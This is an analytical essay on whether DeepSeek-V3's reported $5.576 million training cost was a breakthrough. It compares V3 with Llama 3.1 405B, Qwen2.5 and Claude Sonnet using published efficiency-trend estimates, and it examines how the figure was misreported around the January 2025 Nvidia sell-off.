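The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of this on a model with 229 billion parameters. Replacing the usual penalty with the bonus raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70.7 to 74.5. The MMLU score fell slightly. In smaller models, a penalty for imbalance across a whole batch of texts did as well as the bonus. So the benefit seems to come from letting experts specialise in some kinds of text, and the bonus is one way to allow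 that.

Multi-token prediction gives the network more to learn from each text. An extra module predicts the token after the next one, and DeepSeek trains the whole network on both predictions. Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed a version of this earlier in 2024. DeepSeek can drop the module after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run. In a test on a model of the same size as before, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7, most other scores rose by about two points or less, and the MMLU score fell by one point.

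Both changes are useful but small. Neither improved the 229-billion-parameter model's ability to predict ordinary text by even 1%.

DeepSeek also improved the training text by raising the share of mathematics and programming and removing more repetition. The V3 report includes no test of how much this helped, but better text could explain much of V3's strength in those two subjects.

### Methods that save memory or time

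Multi-head latent attention, a method from V2, compresses the data stored about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when people use the model. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs from them. The same chips can therefore serve more users or handle longer texts.

During pre-training the model processes a whole text at once and doesn't need this store, so the method did little to lower the reported training cost directly. It could have helped indirectly, since DeepSeek's tests on V2 showed better results than with two other memory-saving methods, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust them. The method also needs more arithmetic when the model writes. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens,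 compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

Chips can process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If one number in a large table is unusually big, the scale has to stretch to include it, and many small numbers get rounded to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding up many 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. The program therefore moved the running total to a more precise format after every 128 products.

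DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error of 16-bit versions. Others had experimented with 8-bit training, but DeepSeek said it was the first to show that it worked for such a large model. DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive parts in higher precision, so the actual gain was less than a factor of 2.

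The last method is overlapped communication, which lets data travel between chips while they calculate. In V3's training, communication took about as long as calculation, so doing them in turn would have roughly doubled the training time. To overlap the two, DeepSeek's schedule feeds data into the chain of chips from both ends. Earlier training systems also overlapped some of this work, but DeepSeek's overlapped nearly all of the communication between experts with calculation.

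| Method | Main saving | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Arithmetic per token | V2 |
| Load balancing with a bonus | Slightly better model for the same arithmetic | New at this scale |
| Multi-token prediction | Slightly better model for the same text | Similar proposal in 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when people use the model | V2 |
| 8-bit training | Chip time for the same arithmetic | Smaller experiments elsewhere |
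| Overlapped communication | Time spent waiting for data | Less complete versions elsewhere |

Because only savings in arithmetic count as algorithmic progress, 8-bit training and overlapped communication don't qualify, although they saved DeepSeek real money.

### The elevenfold gap with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. Its training took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11.1 times V3's 2.788 million. Llama is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. It therefore has 405 billion active parameters, 10.9 times V3's 37 billion.

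The two ratios are so close because the training runs were otherwise similar. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, only 5% more than V3's 14.8 trillion. It used H100s, which have the same computing power as the H800s used for V3. By the 6-FLOP rule, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second in both runs.

DeepSeek's engineering, including its use of 8-bit numbers, only brought V3 to about the speed of Meta's conventional model, which used ordinary 16-bit numbers on better-connected chips. The engineering had to make up for the traffic between V3's experts and for the H800's slower links. Almost all of the gap in GPU hours therefore comes from sparsity, which means that V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token.

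V3 cost less to train because it is sparse, but a lower cost alone isn't algorithmic progress. Meta could have cut its own cost elevenfold without any new method by training a dense model with 37 billion parameters on the same text, but that model would have been worse. V3 shows progress because it did as well as a dense model that uses many more parameters per token. How much progress it shows depends on how good Llama was for its size.

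DeepSeek used the same method to test the base models of V3, Llama and Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model that Alibaba released in September 2024. The table combines DeepSeek's results with each model's pre-training compute, calculated with the 6-FLOP rule. The last row measures how well each model predicts the Pile, a public collection of texts, and lower scores are better.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | V3 |
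|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Prediction error on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |

On the exam-style tests, Qwen roughly equalled or beat Llama with a fifth of the compute and without mixture of experts. Llama is therefore a poor baseline on these tests, and a company could have achieved a large part of V3's elevenfold reduction in compute with a conventional design. V3 still scored higher than Qwen on all four tests while using 2.4 times less compute.

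Llama did much better in the last row, where it predicted the Pile slightly better than V3 and far better than Qwen. This was also V3's best result in the comparison, because V3 nearly matched Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. But prediction depends on how similar a model's training text is to the test text, so Qwen's poor result may reflect its data more than its general ability.

Epoch AI also compared V3 with Llama 3 70B, which came out eight months earlier, in April 2024. Llama 3 70B used about twice V3's compute and did much worse, which suggests that V3 reduced the compute needed by more than a factor of 2. Taken together, the comparisons put the reduction at more than a factor of 2 and probably well below 11. They can't narrow it much further, because nobody knows how much extra compute Qwen or Llama 3 70B would have needed to reach V3's scores.

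### Amodei's argument

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off, is the best-known attempt to place V3 on a trend of falling costs. Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting. He praised DeepSeek's handling of the stored attention data and said it had pushed mixture of experts further than anyone before. But he argued that V3 was only an expected point on the trend.

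He started from the idea that training a model with more compute makes it steadily better, while new methods let companies get the same result for less. AI companies regularly find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and rarely 10 times. These gains multiply, so six improvements of 1.2 make training about 3 times as efficient. Costs can therefore fall a lot in a year without a breakthrough.

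Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by early 2025. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, a gap he equated to a factor of 2 in compute. Together these factors give a six- to eightfold reduction, so he concluded that an eightfold lower cost would have been "totally normal". Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so he considered V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

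The fourfold rate was a guess, but it fits other estimates of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check on AI training, gives yearly factors of about 3 for better algorithms and 1.3 for cheaper hardware, which multiply to about 3.9. Patel and colleagues had credited Amodei with a much higher estimate, tenfold, but he didn't use it here.

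But Amodei's estimate allowed too much time between the two models. By his own account, Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the gap was 7 to 10 months. At a fourfold yearly rate, costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. With his factor of 2 for V3's lower quality, the expected cost reduction is a factor of 4.5 to 6.3 instead of 8.

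The factor of 2 for quality is the hardest to check. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of 22 benchmarks and the October 2024 version of Sonnet on 16. Sonnet was clearly better on graduate-level science and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where it scored 50.8% to V3's 42.0%. This fits Amodei's remark that Sonnet remained much better at practical coding. A developer has some freedom to choose tests that suit its model, but these scores give little reason to consider V3 weaker than GPT-4o.

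Amodei's figure for Sonnet's cost is also vague. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between 3.6 and 9 times less. That range includes both his eightfold and the corrected 4.5 to 6.3, so "on trend" is a fair description of his own figures. "Probably not even that" holds only if Sonnet cost near the bottom of the range, which only Anthropic can confirm. He also didn't say what the figure included or what Anthropic paid for its chips.

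Amodei also cited Sonnet's price to users as evidence. It was about ten times lower than that of the original GPT-4, a weaker model released 15 months earlier. Like DeepSeek's own prices, this is weak evidence about training costs.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and the purpose of his essay was to defend American controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would have looked less useful if V3 had shown that a company could do without large numbers of advanced chips. He told ChinaTalk that he had written the essay because newcomers to the subject were misunderstanding a long-running fall in costs. His interests are a reason to check his figures, but outsiders can't check the most important one, the cost of Sonnet.

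Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached a similar view. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency, so those companies could have trained a model like V3 as cheaply by the middle of 2024. Epoch AI, too, had to guess how much compute went into American models.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress have risen over the years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, matching the performance of an image-recognition program from 2012 took 44 times less compute than training the original had. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei cited this figure but thought progress had since become much faster.

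When DeepSeek released R1, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models was about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that same month, used this estimate. The report also put the improvement in several fields of AI at tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year, so threefold is near the top of that range.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. Single benchmarks are a poor way to measure long-term progress, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability, then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. They assumed that

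capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from more compute and b is the quality of its methods and training data.

To find k, they compared large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

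each year. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, the rate was about ninefold.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimate is about fivefold a year using only the first Llama models, fourfold using only Llama 2, and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to discard it. They did leave out distilled models, whose compute doesn't include the teacher model's.

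Their scale also allows a rough check on Amodei's factor of 2. Doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability score. Sonnet's first version scored 1.81, so a model weaker by a factor of 2 would score about 1.69, close to Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and below GPT-4o at 1.77. V3's results against GPT-4o suggest that it should score higher than 1.69. A factor of 2 is more plausible if V3 is compared with the October version of Sonnet, which scored 1.97.

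### Where the gains come from

A single yearly rate hides large differences between methods, some of which help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with invented numbers in which mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If the real pattern is similar, V3's saving from sparsity depends partly on the model's size, and a small laboratory that copied the design would gain less. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which they had too little data to test.

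Progress also moved away from pre-training around the time of V3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' capabilities began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers began putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, but their method also detected a change in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

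Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction errors after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly identical errors after pre-training, and scored 127, 142.5 and 149.

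V3 mostly reflects the older kind of progress, while R1 mostly reflects the newer kind. A rate that includes reasoning models, such as Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, is therefore a demanding standard for V3 alone.

### The case that V3 was ahead of the trend

V3 looks better if one drops Amodei's factor of 2 and treats V3 as equal to GPT-4o and Sonnet, as DeepSeek did. The table shows how much cheaper a model should have become to train in the 7 to 10 months between Sonnet's training and V3's. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million to train, it cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3.

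| Yearly rate | Expected saving if V3 equalled Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 was weaker by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (usual estimate in January 2025) | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| 4 (Amodei, including hardware) | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 2.8 to 4.5 | 5.7 to 8.9 |
| 9 (Ho and colleagues, best methods) | 3.6 to 6.2 | 7.2 to 12.5 |

If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it was ahead of the trend at the rates people believed at the time, and perhaps at the sixfold rate too. If it was weaker by a factor of 2, it was about on trend at most of these rates. The true difference in quality was probably between these two cases. The comparison also uses dollars to measure compute, which would be wrong if Anthropic paid much more or less than $2 for the equivalent of an H800 hour.

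DeepSeek's algorithmic progress looks slightly better once hardware is considered. Amodei's fourfold rate includes gains from cheaper and faster chips, but V3 was trained on the H800, a restricted version of a chip from 2022. More of V3's saving must therefore have come from DeepSeek's own work, so threefold may be the fairer of the two older rates to compare it with.

Among models with published designs and costs, V3 was clearly ahead. Neither Meta nor Alibaba had released a model as good that was trained with so little compute. It is harder to tell whether V3 was also ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because those companies don't publish their methods, but Epoch AI's guess of a six-month lag suggests that it wasn't. V3 may have looked like a larger jump than it was partly because it revealed the kind of methods that the leading companies were already using in private.

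### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Anthropic later gave outsiders a reason to distrust their estimates of its compute. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer published the company's record of pre-training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit is about 30 times V3's pre-training compute.

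Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Some models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic didn't give figures for each model.

The statement quickly led Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), to lower his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed that they took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of some 50,000 H100s, but now thought 25,000 H100s more likely. He also noted that, because the statement said "most", the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

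Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, and McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals. But the disclosure is harder to dismiss as advertising because he also supported lowering a proposed regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

An overestimate of this kind makes later efficiency gains look larger than they are. Suppose a company matches an older model using 10²⁵ FLOP. If the older model took 10²⁶ FLOP but outsiders believe it took 3 × 10²⁶, the company appears to have cut the compute thirtyfold when it actually cut it tenfold.

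The same mistake that makes a new model's saving look too large can also make the normal trend look too slow. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the measured yearly rate doesn't change. But if their estimates are right at the start of a two-year period and three times too high at the end, a measured rate of sixfold a year should be about tenfold, because the newer models used a third of the compute that outsiders assumed.

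Anthropic's statement covers models from 2026, so it doesn't show how much Sonnet cost to train in 2024. The only figure for that model is still Amodei's "a few $10M's", and whether V3 was on trend or ahead of it could depend on whether Sonnet cost $20 million or $50 million.

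## Why was the figure read as a breakthrough, and was the market wrong?

V3 was roughly on the existing trend of falling costs, or somewhat ahead of it, so its training cost alone gave little reason for alarm. Many journalists and investors still treated it as a breakthrough, partly because they misunderstood the figure. But Nvidia's fall doesn't prove that investors misunderstood it, because some of their reasons to sell would have held even if V3 had cost ten times as much.

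### How the figure lost its context

DeepSeek published the $5.576 million in a table, with a note saying the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. As people repeated the figure, they dropped the note first. On 25 January 2025 Jeffrey Emanuel, a software entrepreneur and former investment analyst, published *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, a long essay arguing that Nvidia's shares were too expensive. He named the right model and described its methods in detail, but wrote that DeepSeek claimed a "complete cost" of just over $5 million.

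News reports then began to apply V3's training cost to R1. On 27 January, the day of the sell-off, The Hill reported in *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025) that the company had spent $5.6 million on "its latest models", in the plural. DW's *Why is China's DeepSeek sending AI stocks spinning?* (2025) traced the small budget to a paper of 20 January, but that was the R1 paper, which gave no training cost at the time. By the evening, McKenna had reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had made "its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million". Both the cost and the two months were V3's. An NZ Herald article that was otherwise sceptical of DeepSeek also attributed V3's cost and training time to R1.

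The mix-up barely changed the amount, but it made a month-old figure look like that week's news. It also encouraged comparisons with the cost of o1. McKenna put DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost, which implies that o1 cost $120 million to $200 million, though OpenAI has never published a figure.

### The wrong comparators

The larger errors came from comparing the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* contrasted it with the $5 billion OpenAI had spent the previous year. The Hill contrasted it with the billions American companies had spent on infrastructure and development over several years.

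New Atlas gave a fair comparison and two poor ones almost in one breath. It listed an estimated $60 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2025. The result depends almost entirely on which of these a reader remembers:

| Comparator | Amount | Multiple of $5.576 million | Same kind of cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
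| Final run of Llama 3.1 405B, at $2 a GPU hour | $62 million | 11 | Yes |
| GPT-4, according to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | over $100 million | 18 or more | Unknown |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024, according to the BBC | $5 billion | 900 | No |
| Microsoft's planned AI spending in 2025 | $80 billion | 14,000 | No |

The GPT-4 figure was the most popular comparison and the hardest to interpret. It comes from a 2023 MIT event, where someone asked Altman whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million and he said it was more than that. Lyons (2025) pointed out in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that Altman never explained what he was counting. He could have meant only the final run, since 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost $108 million, or he could have meant everything, including failed runs, data and salaries.

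Lyons also noticed that the two companies had opposite incentives. A company that needs to raise billions benefits from quoting a high cost, which discourages competitors and justifies the fundraising. DeepSeek had few chips and no outside investors, and a low cost helped it impress potential recruits.

The comparison with GPT-4 would have been misleading even if Altman had meant the final run, because GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. The usual estimate at the time was that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of the same ability by a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million in March 2023 would have cost about $15 million by December 2024.

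### The low price as evidence

Emanuel reported that V3 was, by some measurements, about 45 times as efficient to train as other leading models. That is about four times the elevenfold gap in GPU hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the only source he gave was numbers that people had "tossed around online". He found the figure believable partly because DeepSeek charged developers about 95% less than OpenAI and Anthropic did, which he called "one very strong indicator" that the efficiency claims were true.

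This inference holds only if the American companies sold their models at close to cost. Emanuel thought they might have, because he saw no clear sign that they earned much from developers, but Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's margins.

On the day of the sell-off, Willison (2025) recommended the essay in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. He repeated its two ratios, the 45-fold advantage in training and R1's 27-fold lower price, in consecutive sentences and called the first bad news for anyone selling GPUs. A month earlier, he had treated training cost and price separately.

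The gaps in price and training cost were even easier to confuse because they happened to be similar in size. R1's output price was 96% below o1's, and $5.6 million is 94% below $100 million. When the analyst Richard Windsor told DW that DeepSeek's training was "more than 95% cheaper" than OpenAI's, he could have been using either comparison.

### The corrections

Nathan Lambert, the Ai2 researcher who writes Interconnects, corrected the misreading in early January, more than two weeks before the sell-off. In his subtitle, he warned readers not to judge what frontier models cost by the cost of the last training run. He later added a note clarifying that he was mostly criticizing the public's reaction, because DeepSeek had been explicit about what its figure left out. So the error was already common among people who follow AI before R1 was released.

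Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, posted a correction on the day of the market fall. He quoted DeepSeek's statement that the figure excluded earlier research, and wrote that a laboratory could produce such a model with a $6 million run only if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. Elon Musk called this the best analysis he had seen. Baker was right about the exclusion but probably overstated the amount, since the available estimates put the whole V3 project at $31 million to $100 million. McKenna's article wrongly gave $6 million as the cost of R1 near the top and reported Baker's objection further down.

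On 31 January, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a far higher estimate of DeepSeek's spending, which news outlets such as NBC New York repeated. On 10 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost". He also said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). Hassabis runs a competitor and gave no figures for his own models, but his claim about the final round agrees with DeepSeek's report.

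Other sceptics asked whether DeepSeek was lying. The analyst Gene Munster wondered on the BBC whether someone was subsidising the company. Windsor suspected government help with electricity, salaries or computing. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that DeepSeek had used H800s at all. These doubts probably prolonged the misreading by shifting the argument to DeepSeek's honesty. People who asked only whether the $5.6 million was true could mistake evidence that DeepSeek had told the truth for evidence that the whole model cost $5.6 million.

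The misreading persisted in July 2025, when The Japan Times (2025) described V3's $5.6 million as less than a tenth of OpenAI's training costs and compared it with the billions that Meta and Google had spent on chips. It attributed the low cost largely to DeepSeek's use of cheaper H800s, although the figure assumes an ordinary rent of $2 an hour for each H800.

### Why the shares fell anyway

Some corrections came too late. Baker's appeared as the shares were falling, and SemiAnalysis and Hassabis made theirs after the fall. DeepSeek's own note and Lambert's article came before it, but only investors who read technical reports or specialist newsletters would have seen them.

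The corrections also did not remove the main worry. Baker agreed that R1 was far cheaper to use than o1, and he considered this more important than the training figure. An investor could accept everything he wrote and still sell Nvidia. An investor who thought the worry was mistaken could also sell, expecting others to do so on Monday morning.

The timing of the fall is harder to explain. The training cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had talked about DeepSeek on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January. Yet Nvidia's shares rose in the week of R1's release, according to a MarketWatch article reposted as *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, so something must have changed over the weekend.

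One possible explanation is the app. Fortune (2025) blamed the sell-off on weekend excitement about R1 and the app's rise to first place in Apple's store. Anyone could now try the model for free. R1 also displayed its reasoning in full, while o1 showed only a summary. The London Review of Books printed R1's reasoning on a question about inheritance, which repeatedly doubled back with phrases such as "But wait, actually, no" before reaching the right answer. This made the model's ability vivid to people who would never read a table of test scores. The app can explain why attention jumped that weekend, but not why chip shares in particular fell, since a popular chatbot that writes long answers needs a lot of chips.

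Emanuel's essay fits the timing equally well, and it was specifically about Nvidia. MarketWatch reported that it had 35 simultaneous readers on Saturday morning and 1,500 by that night. Well-known investors shared it, and a thread that mentioned it got 13 million views. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a candidate for "the most impactful short research report ever". Emanuel noticed many readers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, and guessed that Nvidia employees had sold their shares after reading it.

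There is no public evidence of those employee sales, and they could explain only a small part of the fall. The selling began in Tokyo before New York opened, and Vistra fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia. The essay may have given investors an argument when they were looking for one. It spread on the same weekend as the app, so nobody can separate their effects using dates alone.

DeepSeek also drew attention because people were surprised that it was Chinese, but this doesn't explain the market fall well. The previous week, Altman had stood beside President Trump to announce the $500 billion data-centre venture. On the Sunday, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. But V3 came from the same Chinese company, and its release in December caused no similar reaction. The pattern of losses also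 doesn't fit a fear of Chinese competition.

Nvidia's high valuation probably explains the size of the fall better than anything DeepSeek did. The shares had gained 171% in 2024. MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 analysts still recommended buying them on 31 January, and none recommended selling. Emanuel put the price at about 20 times expected sales for 2025. Aaron Jacobson, a partner at the venture capital firm NEA, told Fortune that DeepSeek was "a gut check relative to valuations".

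### Does cheaper training mean fewer chips?

Morningstar's *Musings on the AI Meltdown* set out the reasoning that frightened Nvidia's shareholders. If a company could train a good model with fewer and cheaper chips, developers might buy fewer of them, and Nvidia's share price assumed a lot of growth. Emanuel went further, suggesting that expected world demand for computing power should perhaps be divided by 25 or 30.

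Others thought demand for chips could rise instead. On the evening of the sell-off, Fortune's AI editor argued in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) that the danger to Nvidia might be smaller than it looked. He reasoned in Fortune's technology newsletter the next morning that high running costs had kept many organisations from using AI widely, so cheaper models could lead to so many new uses that total demand for chips would rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

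Whether it holds depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose better methods let each chip do g times as much work, and the price of that work falls by the same factor. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, use grows by a factor of g^ε. Each unit of work now needs only 1/g as many chips, so the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

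g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1).

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, this gives:

| Elasticity | Use of AI | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as much | the same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many |

The paradox therefore occurs only when the elasticity is above 1, and for many goods it isn't. For example, a household that replaces its refrigerator with one that uses half the electricity doesn't then buy a second one.

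The calculation also assumes that prices fall in the same proportion as chip costs. If chips account for only half the cost of an AI service, a tenfold gain in chip efficiency lowers the total cost by 45%. To keep the number of chips constant, use would have to grow tenfold in response to a 45% price cut, which requires an elasticity of about 3.9. If the company keeps part of the saving as profit, the required elasticity is higher.

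Training works a little differently, because developers decide how much of it to do. A developer with a fixed budget buys the same number of chips after an efficiency gain and trains a better model with them. If it thinks the better model will earn more, it may raise the budget. Altman said on the Monday night that more compute was "more important now than ever before", according to The Edge Malaysia, though he needed investors to believe in large data centres. In early February Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion of its own money on capital projects in 2025.

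Demand for chips could rise without raising demand for Nvidia's chips. Kahn thought Nvidia had less of an advantage in running models than in training them, because AMD, Groq, Google and Amazon all had competitive products for running them. If Nvidia's share fell from 90% to 60%, the market would have to grow by half for its sales to stay level. Kahn thought market growth could make up for a smaller share.

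Emanuel acknowledged the counterargument that exponential growth in demand soon outweighs any one-off efficiency gain. If demand doubles every year, dividing it by 25 sets it back by only 4.6 years. But an investor paying 20 times annual sales is relying heavily on sales in those years.

Since then, use of AI has grown enormously and Nvidia's sales have nearly doubled in a year. The Jevons paradox predicts this growth, but the growth doesn't measure how strongly demand responds to price, because models also became much better and people would have used them more even at 2025 prices. Demand for chips did not, however, shrink by a factor of 25 or 30, as Emanuel suggested it would.

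### The case for the market

Very few investors can have believed that suggestion on 27 January either. If most had expected Nvidia to lose 96% of its sales, the company would have lost nearly all its value, but it lost 17%. A fall of that size could mean that investors saw a one-in-five chance of a disaster that would wipe out 85% of the company's value, or it could reflect much milder changes in their expectations.

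The simplest formula for the value of a share shows how. If a company pays its owners an amount C next year, the amount grows at a rate g for ever, and investors demand a return of r, then the shares are worth

C ÷ (r − g).

With a required return of 10% and growth of 7%, the value is 33 times C. If expected growth drops to 6.4%, the value falls 17%, to about 28 times C. Raising the required return to 10.6%, because the future seems less certain, has the same effect. No real company grows at one rate forever, but Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) made the same point about more detailed models, in which small changes to these two rates could easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value.

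Emanuel's own worries were mostly of this modest kind. He asked what would happen if Nvidia's sales grew by 85% instead of 100% and its gross margin fell from 75% to 70%. Together these changes would make the next year's gross profit about 14% lower than it would otherwise be, a result that doesn't depend on the $5.6 million figure. He also thought the shares weren't worth 30 times annual earnings if Nvidia's exceptional profits would last only a couple of years.

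R1 also gave investors real evidence that competitors could quickly copy a leading model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and four months later a much smaller company was giving away a model of similar ability. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Fortune that the leading AI companies had "momentary advantages" but no lasting protection against competitors. Capital Brief attributed the sell-off to fear that AI was becoming a commodity. Companies that can't charge much for their models may eventually resist paying Nvidia's prices. This argument depends on the speed of copying, not on whether V3 cost $6 million or $100 million.

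These are all reasonable grounds for selling, but some fit the day's falls better than others. If investors had mainly expected Nvidia's margins to shrink, electricity companies' shares should have held their value, since cheaper chips would let developers run more of them. Instead, some of those companies fell further than Nvidia, which suggests investors doubted how much computing the world would need. Faster imitation also fits less well. Moonshot's release of the strong but expensive Kimi K3 in July 2026 was also news about imitation, yet Nvidia lost far less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because investors had by then seen the first scare pass.

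The defence of the market that fits best is that investors became less certain about demand. That could have happened even if nobody believed the $6 million story. But it doesn't show that nobody did, because an investor who thought V3 had cost a thousandth of OpenAI's budget would also have become less certain about demand.

Better evidence could separate these possibilities. Analysts who expected lower demand for chips would have cut their sales forecasts for Nvidia, and those worried about competition would have cut their margin forecasts. If the forecasts stayed the same while the price fell, investors were probably demanding more compensation for risk. One analyst, Colello (2025), kept Morningstar's estimate of the company's value unchanged in *Nvidia* and attributed the sell-off to R1's unexpectedly good performance, not to V3's cost. The notes that investment funds wrote that weekend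 would be more informative than later accounts.

Minute-by-minute prices would also help show whether the misread figure caused much of the fall. If it did, Nvidia's shares should have risen relative to the market as Baker's post spread on Monday, and again when SemiAnalysis published its much higher estimates on Friday.

The later recovery in Nvidia's shares doesn't prove that the market was wrong, because a risk can be real without coming true. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called the sell-off a "massive overreaction", and Insurance Journal (2026) noted that Nvidia's shares had gained 58% since the sell-off. That put them about 31% above their price on the Friday before the fall. The market's delay in reacting is stronger evidence against it. Investors following the subject closely would have priced in R1 on the day it came out, and V3 a month earlier.

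The fall was probably too large, and the misread figure probably contributed to it. Public evidence cannot prove either claim, and the sell-off itself does not prove that investors mistook the $5.6 million for the full cost.

### The same error in September 2025

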